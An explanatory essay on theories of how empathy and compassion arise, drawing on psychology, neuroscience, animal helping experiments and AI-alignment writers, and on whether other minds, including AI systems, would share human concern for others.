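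Learning can also undo or reverse the match between an observer's feelings and another person's. In 1982 Basil Englis and colleagues repeatedly showed people someone in distress while giving the observers something pleasant. After just 16 trials, the observers' faces and bodies showed indifference to the other person's feelings, or reactions that the researchers called envious and sadistic.

Mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, seem to be similarly changeable. Researchers have recorded them directly in monkeys, and many think they help produce empathy. But when people practise one action while watching a different one, the brain's motor areas mirror less, and sometimes respond more to the mismatched action. Heyes takes this as evidence that mirror neurons get their matching properties from experience, though she says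 nobody has tested this for the areas that deal with feelings, such as the insula.

Roboticists have shown that a machine can learn by association to match human expressions. A person copies the facial expressions of a robot baby, and the robot associates what its camera sees with its own internal state. Afterwards it responds to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. But the robot started with stored categories for human expressions, so it had less to learn than a baby does.

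Adults can also learn how strongly to react by observing other people's reactions. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), women watched people receive painful stimulation and rated how bad it made them feel. Each woman then saw ratings that supposedly came from another viewer. These were always higher than her own first ratings in one group and always lower in the other. Both groups moved towards the ratings they saw, and the change lasted when they watched new victims without seeing anyone else's ratings. Ratings from a computer had less influence, so the women were not just copying numbers.

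The women who saw high ratings offered to spend 26.1 minutes helping the victim, up from 20.8. Those who saw low ratings reported less empathy but did not offer less help. This shows that other people can raise or lower empathy, but it doesn't explain how the women came to feel it.

### Predicting others with one's own mind

A third explanation starts from the need to predict what other people will do. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a brain is too complicated for anyone to work out from scratch, though we might work out how a car runs that way. But each of us has a brain much like other people's, so we can put it into a state similar to theirs, see what it does, and use the result as a prediction.

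Yudkowsky calls this prediction "empathy", and reserves "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. He thinks evolution could get from empathy to sympathy in a short step, because the machinery for imitating another person's state already existed. Feeling bad when your relatives or allies feel bad is a simple urge that leads you to help them in many situations.

It is less obvious that imitating another person's state would make anyone share it. In a discussion of the idea, one reader described turning around a losing game and chuckling at the opponent's imagined dismay. The reader had modelled the dismay well, but enjoyed it rather than sharing it.

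If we understand other people's pain through the same processes that produce our own, dulling our own pain should reduce empathy. The evidence is mixed. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports this effect in people whose pain had been dulled by hypnosis. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 people whose right hand felt less pain after they used a fake painkilling gel reacted just as strongly to pictures of injured right hands as to pictures of injured left hands. People may imagine how unpleasant an injury is without simulating the sensation in the same part of the body.

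A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, reports that these patients judged other people's pain from their faces about as well as anyone else, and could tell from verbal descriptions which situations were painful. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower and felt less distress than other people did.

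In a later study, Danziger's group scanned the brains of such patients. According to the review *Walking a fine line*, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded to other people's pain in both the patients and the comparison group. The magazine *The Psychologist* adds that empathy scores correlated with activity in perspective-taking regions only in the patients. They may have used perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate other people's pain.

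People can be distressed by someone else's pain without ever having felt pain themselves, which counts against any theory that we can share only feelings we have had. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* quotes the neuroscientist Marco Loggia, who asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail. A defender of simulation can reply that patients who cannot feel pain still know fear and sadness, and may use those to understand it. The insula may also respond to anything important, not specifically to pain. But the patients did worse when they could not see a reaction, so experience of pain seems to help when there are few other cues.

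Yudkowsky argues that other kinds of minds may have no use for self-simulation. A human brain can't quickly rewire itself, so it predicts people with the equipment it has. A computer program could model a human as a separate process, with different methods, and never enter a similar state itself. It wouldn't feel the pain it modeled, because the model would be just another hypothesis about the world. He suggests imagining a complicated machine with levers, some of which produce coins and some of which fire a bullet. You would learn what each lever did, but you wouldn't feel sorry for the machine.

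### Spillover in a learned reward model

Even an agent that models others separately might describe their situations in the same terms as its own. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that this is enough to produce empathy by default. A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn a reward model from those it has experienced and use it to judge how good or bad new ones are. It also uses one concept of "being hurt" for everybody, since separate concepts for itself and others would need about twice the storage and experience. If the brain therefore represents "you are hurt" much like "I am hurt", the reward model may rate both as bad.

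On this view, mirror neurons are unremarkable. They respond to an action no matter who performs it, just as other neurons respond to an object wherever it appears.

Suppose a learner describes situations with three features: whether someone is hurt, whether it is me, and whether it is someone else. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, "I am hurt" is (1, 1, 0) and "you are hurt" is (1, 0, 1). The learner gives each feature a weight, starting at zero, and predicts how good a situation will be by adding the weights of the features present. After each experience, it subtracts its prediction from the result and adds half of the difference to the weight of each feature present.

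Being hurt is worth −10 to the learner. The first time it happens, the learner has predicted 0, so the error is −10 and the weights for "someone is hurt" and "it is me" both fall to −5. It now predicts −10 for its own injuries. It also predicts −5 for yours, because they share the feature "someone is hurt", even though your injuries have never been bad for it.

Millidge predicts from this that empathy should come in degrees and be stronger towards those who resemble us. It should be common among mammals and birds, whose brains combine a general model of the world with a learned reward model. Millidge also suggests that psychopathy may be a fault in the reward model, which would explain why people with it are often bad at learning from punishment as well as low in empathy.

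### Tofu, feta and the correction

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that the spillover is real but hardly lasts. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) compares it to how people feel about tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu may be pleased at the first sight of feta, but one bite shows that it is a different food. Adults can love one and hate the other. Byrnes says that "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, because only the first fills me up. The same goes for my pain and Ahmed's.

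In the example, the correction starts as soon as the learner sees you get hurt and feels no pain. It predicted −5 and got 0, so it adds 2.5 to the weights for "someone is hurt" and "it is someone else". Here is what happens if the two kinds of injury alternate:

| Latest experience | Weight: someone is hurt | Weight: it is me | Weight: it is someone else | Prediction for my injury | Prediction for yours |
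|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am hurt | −5 | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| You are hurt | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 |
| I am hurt | −3.75 | −6.25 | 2.5 | −10 | −1.25 |
| You are hurt | −3.13 | −6.25 | 3.13 | −9.38 | 0 |
| I am hurt | −3.44 | −6.56 | 3.13 | −10 | −0.31 |

Each new injury to the learner brings back some of the spillover, but only a quarter as much as the time before. The learner soon fears its own injuries but is indifferent to yours. It can still understand your situation as well as before, because it uses the same concept of being hurt for both of you.

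If the learner couldn't tell itself from others, it could never make this correction, but it would also hardly protect itself. If it saw nine injuries to others for each of its own, it would learn to predict about −1 for every injury, including its own.

Some mistaken reactions might survive because they are harmless. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes considers why adults still wince when they see someone else punched in the stomach. Tensing your muscles is so easy that it is worth doing 50 times unnecessarily to be ready for one real punch, so a brain has little reason to unlearn it. But this doesn't explain why people make large sacrifices for others, because a learner has strong reason to correct mistakes that lead to such sacrifices.

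When readers raised a similar objection, Millidge partly accepted it. People do lose empathy as they get used to seeing suffering. In other cases, Millidge suggested, the brain uses the spillover as a raw signal, which another mechanism could turn into pleasure or displeasure depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Millidge thereby concedes most of Byrnes's point, because lasting concern then depends on the extra mechanism and doesn't simply come with the reward model.

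Another possibility is that the prediction keeps coming true. In a close family, your child's misery usually does make your own day worse. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes four online experiments that tested this with 1,500 American adults. For some participants, a character's happiness predicted that they would gain money, while for others it predicted the opposite. Those who gained when the character was happy later reported more empathy for the character in new situations. USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, reports that in the final experiment they were also more likely to choose a gift card the character would like, or hesitated longer before choosing another, even when doing so lost them points.

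People can learn to care about someone whose happiness benefits them, and they keep caring for a while after the benefit stops. Byrnes doubts that such concern would last. He was not allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't keep avoiding cars out of habit once he had a licence. In the same way, a learner whose concern depends on shared interests should lose it when those interests diverge. The gift card experiment doesn't settle this, because finding out whether the concern fades would take a much longer period of unrewarded kindness.

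Learned matching faces a similar difficulty, since associations weaken when the sign of a feeling keeps appearing without the feeling. Heyes has a better answer than Millidge, which is that people keep reacting to the same events together, and this renews the link. She also accepts that the link can weaken, and cites evidence that medical training reduces empathy. But the link is only a tendency to feel what others feel, and someone who feels another's distress may just want to get away from it, as Mara did.

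### A built-in reward for sympathy

Byrnes's own explanation is that evolution added a source of real reward, which *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) calls "Sympathy Reward." It makes us feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. If your injury in the example produces a real reward of −4, the learner's prediction for your injuries settles at −4 and stays there because it is now correct.

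The difficulty is that the older parts of the brain, which Byrnes thinks hand out rewards, can't understand a sentence like "Ahmed is miserable". Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, suggests how they might manage without understanding it:

1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of moving, and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person". The brain learns to switch it on even when that person is somewhere else.
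2. For a fraction of a second, the signal turns attention away from one's own body. Any feeling that the brain represents at that moment is likely to be the other person's.
3. A part of the brain that has learned to recognise one's own pleasure and displeasure now responds to the other person's. It learns only while one is attending to one's own body, so it never finds out that this feeling belonged to someone else.
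4. The brain turns the result into a real reward.

The third step keeps the spillover from being corrected. In the example, a learner that stopped updating its weights whenever it thought about you would keep predicting −5 for your injuries. With the fourth step, the prediction gives the learner a reason to avoid your getting hurt.

The size and direction of the reward depend on the relationship. In simplified form,

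reward = friendship × importance × how the other person seems to feel.

Suppose friendship is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, and importance ranges from 0 to 1. If a friend's misery is −8 and the encounter has an importance of 0.5, the reward is 1 × 0.5 × −8 = −4. For an enemy in the same situation it is +4, so the same circuit produces both compassion and pleasure in someone's misfortune. Simple spillover can't explain that pleasure, because it would make everyone's pain unpleasant to us.

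Byrnes compares sympathy with fear of spiders. If your brain punished you only while you could see a spider, you would soon learn to close your eyes, even with the spider still there. To prevent this, the brain has to generalise *before* it assigns the reward, so that just believing a spider is nearby feels bad. Sympathy works the same way, which is why it can hurt to hear that a friend far away is ill.

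The reward still depends on what you believe and pay attention to, so you can also avoid the discomfort by looking away, telling yourself that the victim is fine, or coming to see them as unimportant, an enemy or less than a person. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things, and that the urge to relieve suffering and the urge to ignore it have the same source. In his view, we often keep ourselves from looking away partly because we get a separate reward for imagining that others admire us.

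This is the most complete of the five explanations, but it has the least direct evidence. Byrnes is confident that inborn detectors for other people exist, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and can only guess where most of them are. Researchers could look for them by tracing where the brain's face detectors send their signals. Until someone finds them, the best argument for the theory is that concern can last only if something prevents learning from erasing it, and these circuits would do that.

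### What to expect from other minds

Suppose we met a mind with a different body and a different history. Whether it would share our feelings depends on which explanation is right:

| Explanation | When it would share our feelings |
|---|---|
| Inherited mechanism | If its ancestors did better by catching feelings, and it recognises the signs of ours |
| Learned matching | If its own feelings often occur together with signs of similar feelings in us |
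| Self-simulation | If its own mind is the best model of ours that it has |
| Lasting spillover | If it has a learned reward model and describes us in much the same terms as itself |
| Built-in sympathy reward | If something gave it a circuit that turns our apparent feelings into real rewards |

The learned matching account leaves the most room for empathy between minds of different ancestry. Heyes thinks dogs and their owners learn to catch each other's emotions because the same loud noises startle them and the same visitors please them. A mind less like ours could do this too, if it had feelings of some sort and lived alongside us. But this kind of learning links emotions that occur together, whether or not they match, so a mind that usually did well when we did badly would learn to enjoy our distress.

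Self-simulation is the least hopeful route to empathy. The more a mind differs from ours, the less accurately it would predict us by imitating us, so the more reason it would have to model us in some other way. Yudkowsky imagines aliens that keep treaties with us because they fear reprisals but feel no sympathy for us. He does not think all aliens must be like this, because mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again.

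Millidge expects spillover to depend on how similar to itself a mind thinks we are. A more capable mind might recognise deeper similarities between its situation and ours, which would extend its empathy, or draw finer distinctions, which would narrow it. Byrnes thinks its empathy would narrow wherever the distinction affects its own rewards, so it could understand our suffering in detail and not mind it at all.

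However, Byrnes's argument assumes that the mind keeps learning, as people do. If the learner in the example stopped learning after the first row of the table, it would care about your injuries indefinitely. Engineers who want to build such an overlap into a machine could in principle stop its training too, but they would have to do so before it had seen many cases in which someone else got hurt and it didn't.

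## Is compassion an accident of human ancestry?

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. Worker bees kill their brothers, and queens kill their daughters. Darwin thought unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would try to stop them.

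Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human, so he did not conclude that conscience is an accident. He argued that attachment to companions is always present, whereas hunger soon passes. An animal that took a companion's food would later remember its hunger only faintly but would feel just as attached to the companion, so it would regret what it had done. Language would then let the group tell its members how to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience. An intelligent bee would feel the same inner struggle, but it would believe it had a duty to kill.

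The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the hive's numbers. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had controlled theirs by killing baby girls. If Darwin was right, a bee with a working conscience might still kill its brother, so compassion could be rare even if every intelligent social animal has some sense of right and wrong.

### The argument that kindness is contingent

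Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares think compassion is probably rare. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces human kindness to the particular history of our primate ancestors.

One reason to think compassion is an accident of human ancestry is that other traits could have served the same purpose. Kindness presumably spread because kind people found allies more easily, but an agent could also win allies by building up a long record of honesty, or by having a mind that others can read, so that they know what it will do. Two agents might even merge into one with their combined aims, so neither could betray the other.

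Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens that can sense exactly how closely they are related. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the relative is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of 50%, so helping one is worthwhile when the benefit is more than twice the loss. For first cousins, at 12.5%, the benefit must be more than eight times the loss. An alien that followed this rule exactly would give up a great deal for its family but nothing for a drowning stranger, unless it expected something in return. Our ancestors couldn't measure relatedness so precisely, so they relied on looser feelings of friendship and family love, which people can feel for anyone.

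Concern can also take many forms. An agent has to weigh its partner's aims against its own, decide how long to be patient with a partner who gives nothing back, decide which kinds of cheating to overlook, and spot those who only pretend to care. Small differences can matter a lot. In Salahshour and Couzin's model, a moderately caring player could resist selfish partners, but a more caring one could not. If there were only five such choices, with four options each, concern could take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms, and people might recognise few of them as kindness.

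The strength of this point depends on how many combinations would survive. Selection might eliminate nearly all of them, as it would the more caring player, and leave only forms familiar to us. Yudkowsky and Soares give no estimate, and a single planet probably provides too little evidence for a good one.

Human empathy may also depend on a quirk of the human brain, if we wince at other people's injuries because we use our own minds to predict people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to arms. Someone who had seen only human arms might expect every arm to need soft skin and blood, but a robot arm works without either. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that even a second run of primate evolution might not produce kindness again. The robot arm shows that other designs can work, but it isn't evidence of how often evolution would find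 them.

Critics reply that kindness occurs often and reliably in nature, so it may be contingent but is hardly unnatural. That is fair, but it doesn't tell us whether to expect kindness elsewhere. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, because sight is useful to almost anything that moves. Feathers seem to have evolved once, and about 10,000 species of birds inherited them. Both are natural, but we have much more reason to expect eyes on another planet than feathers. To judge whether compassion is likely to arise elsewhere, we therefore have to count how many times it evolved independently rather than how many species have it.

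### The argument that competition produces kindness

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge asks whether human values could survive among many competing AI systems. Millidge argues that harsh competition produced our values, in response to the common fear that it would eliminate everything except the drive to reproduce. Competition rewards cooperation because a group whose members work together can defeat individuals who fight alone.

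Millidge thinks we have some of our less attractive emotions because cooperation needs protection from cheats. Anger makes us punish cheats, and envy makes us resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Many other animals share these drives, along with affection, play and curiosity, as pet owners can see.

On this view, values are compressed game theory. "Do not steal" stands in for a long calculation about what other people will do to a thief. Each generation puts such rules into a more abstract form, until philosophers produce theories like Kant's. Millidge expects other societies of competing agents to arrive at similar rules, but only under six conditions:

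| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A group can stand up to any one member, so nobody can simply ignore the rest |
| Gains from trade | Agents with completely opposed aims have nothing to offer each other |
| Policing of cheats | Without it, cheats do better than cooperators |
| Memory and reputation | An agent that cheats today suffers for it later |
| Communication | Large groups can't coordinate without it |
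| Limited computation | An agent that could work out every case exactly would not need rules of thumb |

Kindness to strangers in Bear and Rand's model depends on the last condition.

Several readers of the transcript doubted that this leads to caring. One said that corporations also have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. In Millidge's account, competition leads to cooperation, which leads to values such as friendship, but another reader thought that people value friendship first and cooperate as a result. Millidge conceded that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that the resulting cooperation need not include humans or resemble our values.

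Evidence from other animals can test both arguments. If Millidge is right, concern for others should have evolved separately in unrelated species that live under these conditions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, unrelated species should mostly cooperate by other means.

### Rats that free and spare other rats

The best-known evidence of concern in a small-brained animal comes from an experiment that Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues published in 2011. They shut one rat in a plastic tube and let another roam around it. With practice, the free rat learned to open the door. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chance of a rat opening the tube was 77% when another rat was inside and 10% when the tube was empty. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* describes a version with a second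 container holding chocolate. The free rats typically opened both and shared the chocolate, although they could have eaten it all first.

The free rat may have wanted company rather than the other rat's freedom. In later experiments, rats new to the task did not keep opening the door when doing so released the trapped rat into a more distant chamber.

Nugroho and colleagues also doubt that the trapped rat needed help. Rats and hamsters live in burrows, which are much like tubes. In their first experiment, hamsters were inside an open tube in about 48 of 120 photographs, while chance would predict about 10. In an earlier study, rats that had spent ten minutes locked in a tube learned to press a lever to get back in. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* likewise attributes apparent rescues to the mice's interest in the tube.

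A newer design deals with several of these objections. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026) put a transparent divider in the arena that kept the two rats apart after the door opened. Each free rat had twelve daily sessions and counted as an opener if it released the trapped rat in at least a third of them. Five of eight rats became openers for a cagemate, and four of eight for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats became openers.

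A desire for company can't be the whole reason, because these rats moved further apart once the door was open. When the researchers reduced activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, the rats became less friendly towards each other but still opened the door. Interest in the tube can't be the whole reason either, because some of the rats with an empty tube should then have learned to open it.

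The rats may still have acted to relieve their own distress, since a trapped rat that squeaks and struggles is unpleasant to be near and freeing it may put an end to that. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* cites a finding that rats free their partners less often after taking a drug that reduces anxiety, and suggests that the drug reduced their sympathy, but it may instead have reduced their own alarm. In another experiment, researchers used a cylinder so tight that the rat inside struggled and soiled itself, and the free rats avoided it. Nugroho and colleagues count this as evidence against empathy, but catching another's fear can also lead to avoidance, as it did when Mara caught the cyclist's fright and hurried away.

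Some door-opening may also be habit. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats which had repeatedly freed a companion kept opening the box when it was empty.

Other experiments measure how much rats will give up to spare another rat a shock. *Exploring rodent prosociality* describes one in which two levers each gave a rat a food pellet, but one also gave its neighbour an electric shock. Rats started to avoid the harmful lever, but they avoided it less when it gave three pellets and the harmless one still gave one. Many rats therefore seem to value two extra pellets more than sparing a neighbour a shock. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* found that rats pressed a lever less often when it would shock another rat, but reduced their pressing far more when it would shock them.

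Rats evidently give a little weight to one another's distress, but experimenters haven't yet determined whether the rats act out of concern or to relieve their own alarm. Batson distinguished these motives in people by giving them an easy way to leave, and the same test should work on rats.

### Strangers and foster families

Rats don't need to recognise other rats as relatives to help them. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of a different strain. After living with one rat of the other strain, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth with foster families of another strain later helped strangers that looked like their foster family, but not rats of their own strain.

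This result is relevant to the aliens with exact instincts about kinship. Rats use familiarity as a rough guide to who belongs with them, which can lead them to help unrelated animals. Any animal that learns who its family is by growing up with them will make the same mistake, and that must include many species. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, treat this imprecision as a peculiarity of our ancestors, who lacked a better method.

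The preference for familiar strains disappeared in the experiment with the divider, possibly because rats are choosier about whom they want to meet than about whom they will let out. With eight rats in each condition, the experiment could have missed a fairly large preference, although the second group showed none either.

### Comfort and first aid

Consolation is a simpler kind of help, because the helper needs only to approach and touch. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior* lists rodents, primates, elephants and corvids (the crow family) among the animals that console others. Chimpanzees, for example, embrace and groom the losers of fights. They may do this to protect themselves, because a defeated chimpanzee sometimes attacks whoever is nearby.

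Voles offer a more controlled comparison. In 2016 James Burkett and colleagues reported that prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, spent more time grooming a familiar companion that had received shocks out of their sight. The grooming voles' stress hormones rose to match the companion's. Prairie voles did not console strangers, and meadow voles, a closely related species that lives mostly alone, did not console at all. This fits Millidge's view that concern follows from a cooperative way of life, because the two species share nearly all their ancestry but differ in how they live.

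Consolation also helps the consoler. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice became stressed themselves when a cagemate was in pain, then groomed it and licked its injury. A stress hormone fell in both animals, according to a commentary, *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*. A mouse might therefore groom its cagemate to feel better itself. Even so, the injured mouse is better off than it would be if the other mouse ran away.

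In *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues put anaesthetised mice in front of awake ones. The awake mice sniffed and groomed the unconscious mice, then bit their mouths and pulled out their tongues, and stopped when the unconscious mice began to move. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Lab Mice Appear to Offer First Aid Care to Their Unconscious Companions*, the awake mice pulled the tongue in more than half of cases. When the researchers had put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, tongue-pulling removed it 80% of the time. The treatment opened the airway, and the unconscious mice woke sooner.

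Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found much the same and showed why the treatment works. Pinching an anaesthetised mouse's tongue woke it sooner, but pinching its paw or back did not. The two teams' results differ in some details. Sun's mice also treated dead companions, at least for a while, while Cao's did not. Sun's team found more of the vigorous treatment between familiar mice, whereas in Cao's experiments only females treated strangers less than familiar ones.

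The treatment works, but this doesn't show that the mice intend it to. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points out that Sun's team laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, a position mice rarely rest in. The team laid the "sleeping" mice, which were apparently also under anaesthetic, on their bellies, and the other mice mostly ignored them. The odd position and the open mouth may therefore have triggered ordinary grooming. Arakawa adds that mice also sometimes eat each other, so anyone who infers a wish to rescue from the treatment should also infer a wish to murder from the cannibalism. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason, quoted in Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, thinks the mice are just curious.

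Burkett argues in a Michigan Public report (2025) that the mice cannot be reacting by reflex, because they treat familiar companions more than they treat strangers. This doesn't follow, because mice know each other by smell, and a familiar smell could strengthen an automatic reaction without the mouse considering who the other mouse is.

Darwin had a better argument against narrow instincts. He described an old, completely blind pelican that was very fat, so its companions must have fed it for a long time. Blind pelicans are too rare for evolution to have produced an instinct to feed them, so he thought the birds must have acted from something more general. Mice presumably seldom meet unconscious companions either, but their general tendency could be grooming rather than sympathy, so the argument doesn't refute Arakawa. Turning the unconscious mice over would be a simple test.

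### Rescue without much sign of sympathy

Ants also rescue each other. The African ant *Megaponera analis* raids termites, and many of its fighters lose limbs. DocCheck's *Wenn Mäuse Erste Hilfe leisten* reports that healthy ants carry the injured back to the nest, where they can recover. Two chemicals, dimethyl disulfide and dimethyl trisulfide, trigger the rescue. Mathematical models suggest that these rescues make colonies nearly a third larger.

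This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that other traits can serve the same function as compassion. The injured ant gets home and the colony benefits, and a reaction to two smells seems to be enough to produce the rescue. We can't be certain that ants feel nothing, and a chemical trigger doesn't prove it, since smell probably influences how mice treat each other too. But the ant can rescue its companion without representing that companion's distress.

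The difference shows when the situation changes. An ant with this reaction alone would presumably ignore an injured companion that did not smell right. The rats in the separated test learned over several days to open a door unlike anything wild rats encounter, and did so only when another rat was behind it. Whatever their motive, they can find new ways to satisfy it. An animal that wants a companion to be safe can help in more situations than one that reacts to a smell, so flexible learners may benefit from something like concern.

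Ants also meet Millidge's conditions fairly well. They have roughly equal power, communicate constantly, and can't calculate much, and workers of many species punish nestmates that lay their own eggs. They cooperate on a huge scale, but without any obvious affection. The conditions may be enough for cooperation, but whether it comes with concern seems to depend on something more.

### Parental care as the common root

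Darwin thought this further ingredient was care for the young. He believed that pleasure in company probably grew out of affection between parents and offspring, which natural selection then extended to other members of the group.

In 2026, a team led by Weizhe Hong found direct evidence for this in mice. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* reports that mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. Both activities released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. When the researchers silenced neurons that had been active while a mouse cared for pups, it comforted adults less. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers* adds that grooming pups also depended on the neurons that were active during comforting. The two sets of neurons overlapped only partly.

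These neurons are in the medial preoptic area, deep in the brain. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that damage to this area stops female rats from retrieving and grooming their young, and that researchers have found the same in mice, marmosets and sheep. The circuit for mothering therefore seems to be very old.

Parental feeling also extends to other animals' young. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put pups on the far side of a shallow pool, which mice dislike entering. They tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that had lived with the mothers but were not related to the pups. In the deepest water, 20 millimetres, the virgins retrieved pups better than the mothers did, although they were clumsier and often dropped them. Later the researchers put the pups in tubes, and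 every mouse that opened a tube also took out the pups. An interest in tubes can't explain these results, as it might in some of the experiments with adults, and the mice had to do something unpleasant to help.

If the circuits for comforting adults came from the circuits for mothering, the reader who disputed Millidge's order of events was probably right about mammals. Caring about someone came first, because helpless young died without it. Competition and cooperation among adults then gave this feeling a new use. Ants also feed and protect their young, but most workers never have offspring of their own, and they treat the colony's larvae alike. They may never have needed an attachment to a particular individual that evolution could extend to adults.

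### How many times did it evolve?

Rats, mice, voles and chimpanzees all descend from early mammals whose mothers fed their young, and they still use much the same brain circuit and hormones to do so. If they inherited concern for others along with that circuit, they count as one case of concern evolving, not four, just as all birds count as one case of feathers evolving. Stronger evidence that concern has a common root in parental care therefore weakens the case that it evolved independently. Hong's experiment supports Darwin, but it also undermines much of what Millidge's appeal to other mammals seemed to show.

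Shared ancestry doesn't make the evidence worthless, though. Primates and rodents diverged more than 60 million years ago, so selection has had time to remove traits that were harmful or useless. Whales lost their hind legs in less time. If concern for companions has lasted in many lineages that live very differently, it is probably useful in many of them, or at least does little harm.

A sceptic can answer that mammals couldn't lose the tendency to comfort other adults. They have to care for their young, and if the same neurons drive both behaviours, selection can't easily remove one without damaging the other. But the neurons overlap only partly, which suggests that this is not a firm constraint. Meadow voles raise their young but don't console other adults, so evolution can evidently separate the two. That makes it more likely that prairie voles console each other because it benefits them.

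Birds are the best candidates for a second origin of concern for others. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and the two groups seem to have evolved prolonged care for their young separately. If crows console each other, concern may have evolved twice, both times in animals that raise helpless young and live in groups. The two origins would not be completely independent, because birds and mammals inherited related hormones and a preoptic area from their common ancestor.

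Care that extends only to the young has evolved many more times. Darwin knew that spiders, earwigs and starfish care for their young, though none of them are known for comforting adults. He also thought that lions sympathise only with their own young, because he did not know how social lions are. His wider point still fits the voles, since parental feeling seems to extend to other adults only in species whose members depend on one another.

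Compassion is probably not an accident of *human* ancestry, because its basic parts are much older than humans. It is harder to say whether it is an accident of mammalian ancestry. The evidence is consistent with the idea that intelligent animals which raise helpless young and rely on their companions tend to end up caring about them. It gives much less reason to expect compassion from a mind that never had young to look after.

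### Kindness beyond the group

The compassion described so far is fairly limited. Darwin observed that social animals sympathise with members of their own community but not with their whole species, and that some herds expel a wounded animal or gore it to death. He thought this might protect the herd from predators that would follow an injured member, but that would not make the behaviour any kinder.

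Yudkowsky and Soares think that concern for everyone needed a further series of accidents. In If Anyone Builds It, they argue that the belief that God made all humans was important in ending slavery, and that this belief may have spread partly because it led Christians to send missionaries. They would like to think people would have reached the same conclusion by another route, but they doubt it. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

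Human history offers some evidence against the view that compassion is an accident of ancestry. In China, the followers of Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone about four centuries before Christianity, and Buddhists taught compassion for all living things at around the same time. People have arrived at the idea more than once, but acting on it has been harder. The Mohists died out as a school within about three hundred years, and Buddhist and Christian societies both kept slaves for many centuries.

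## Does useful concern survive power and reflection?

If concern for others spread because it brought people allies, trading partners and a good reputation, it might disappear if people became so powerful that they no longer needed anyone's goodwill. It might also disappear if they worked out what purpose their concern served and found an easier way to get the same benefits.

### Creatures who cannot fight back

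In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined that we shared the world with rational creatures too weak ever to make us "feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we treated them. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that our compassion would be their only protection. He thought we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

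Hume reached this conclusion because he thought rules of justice exist only for their usefulness and stop binding us when they stop being useful. Survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, and a good man stranded among bandits may defend himself with somebody else's sword. Between people of similar strength, property rules prevent constant fighting. Hume's weak creatures can't resist, so the stronger side would give something up by following the rules and get nothing in return.

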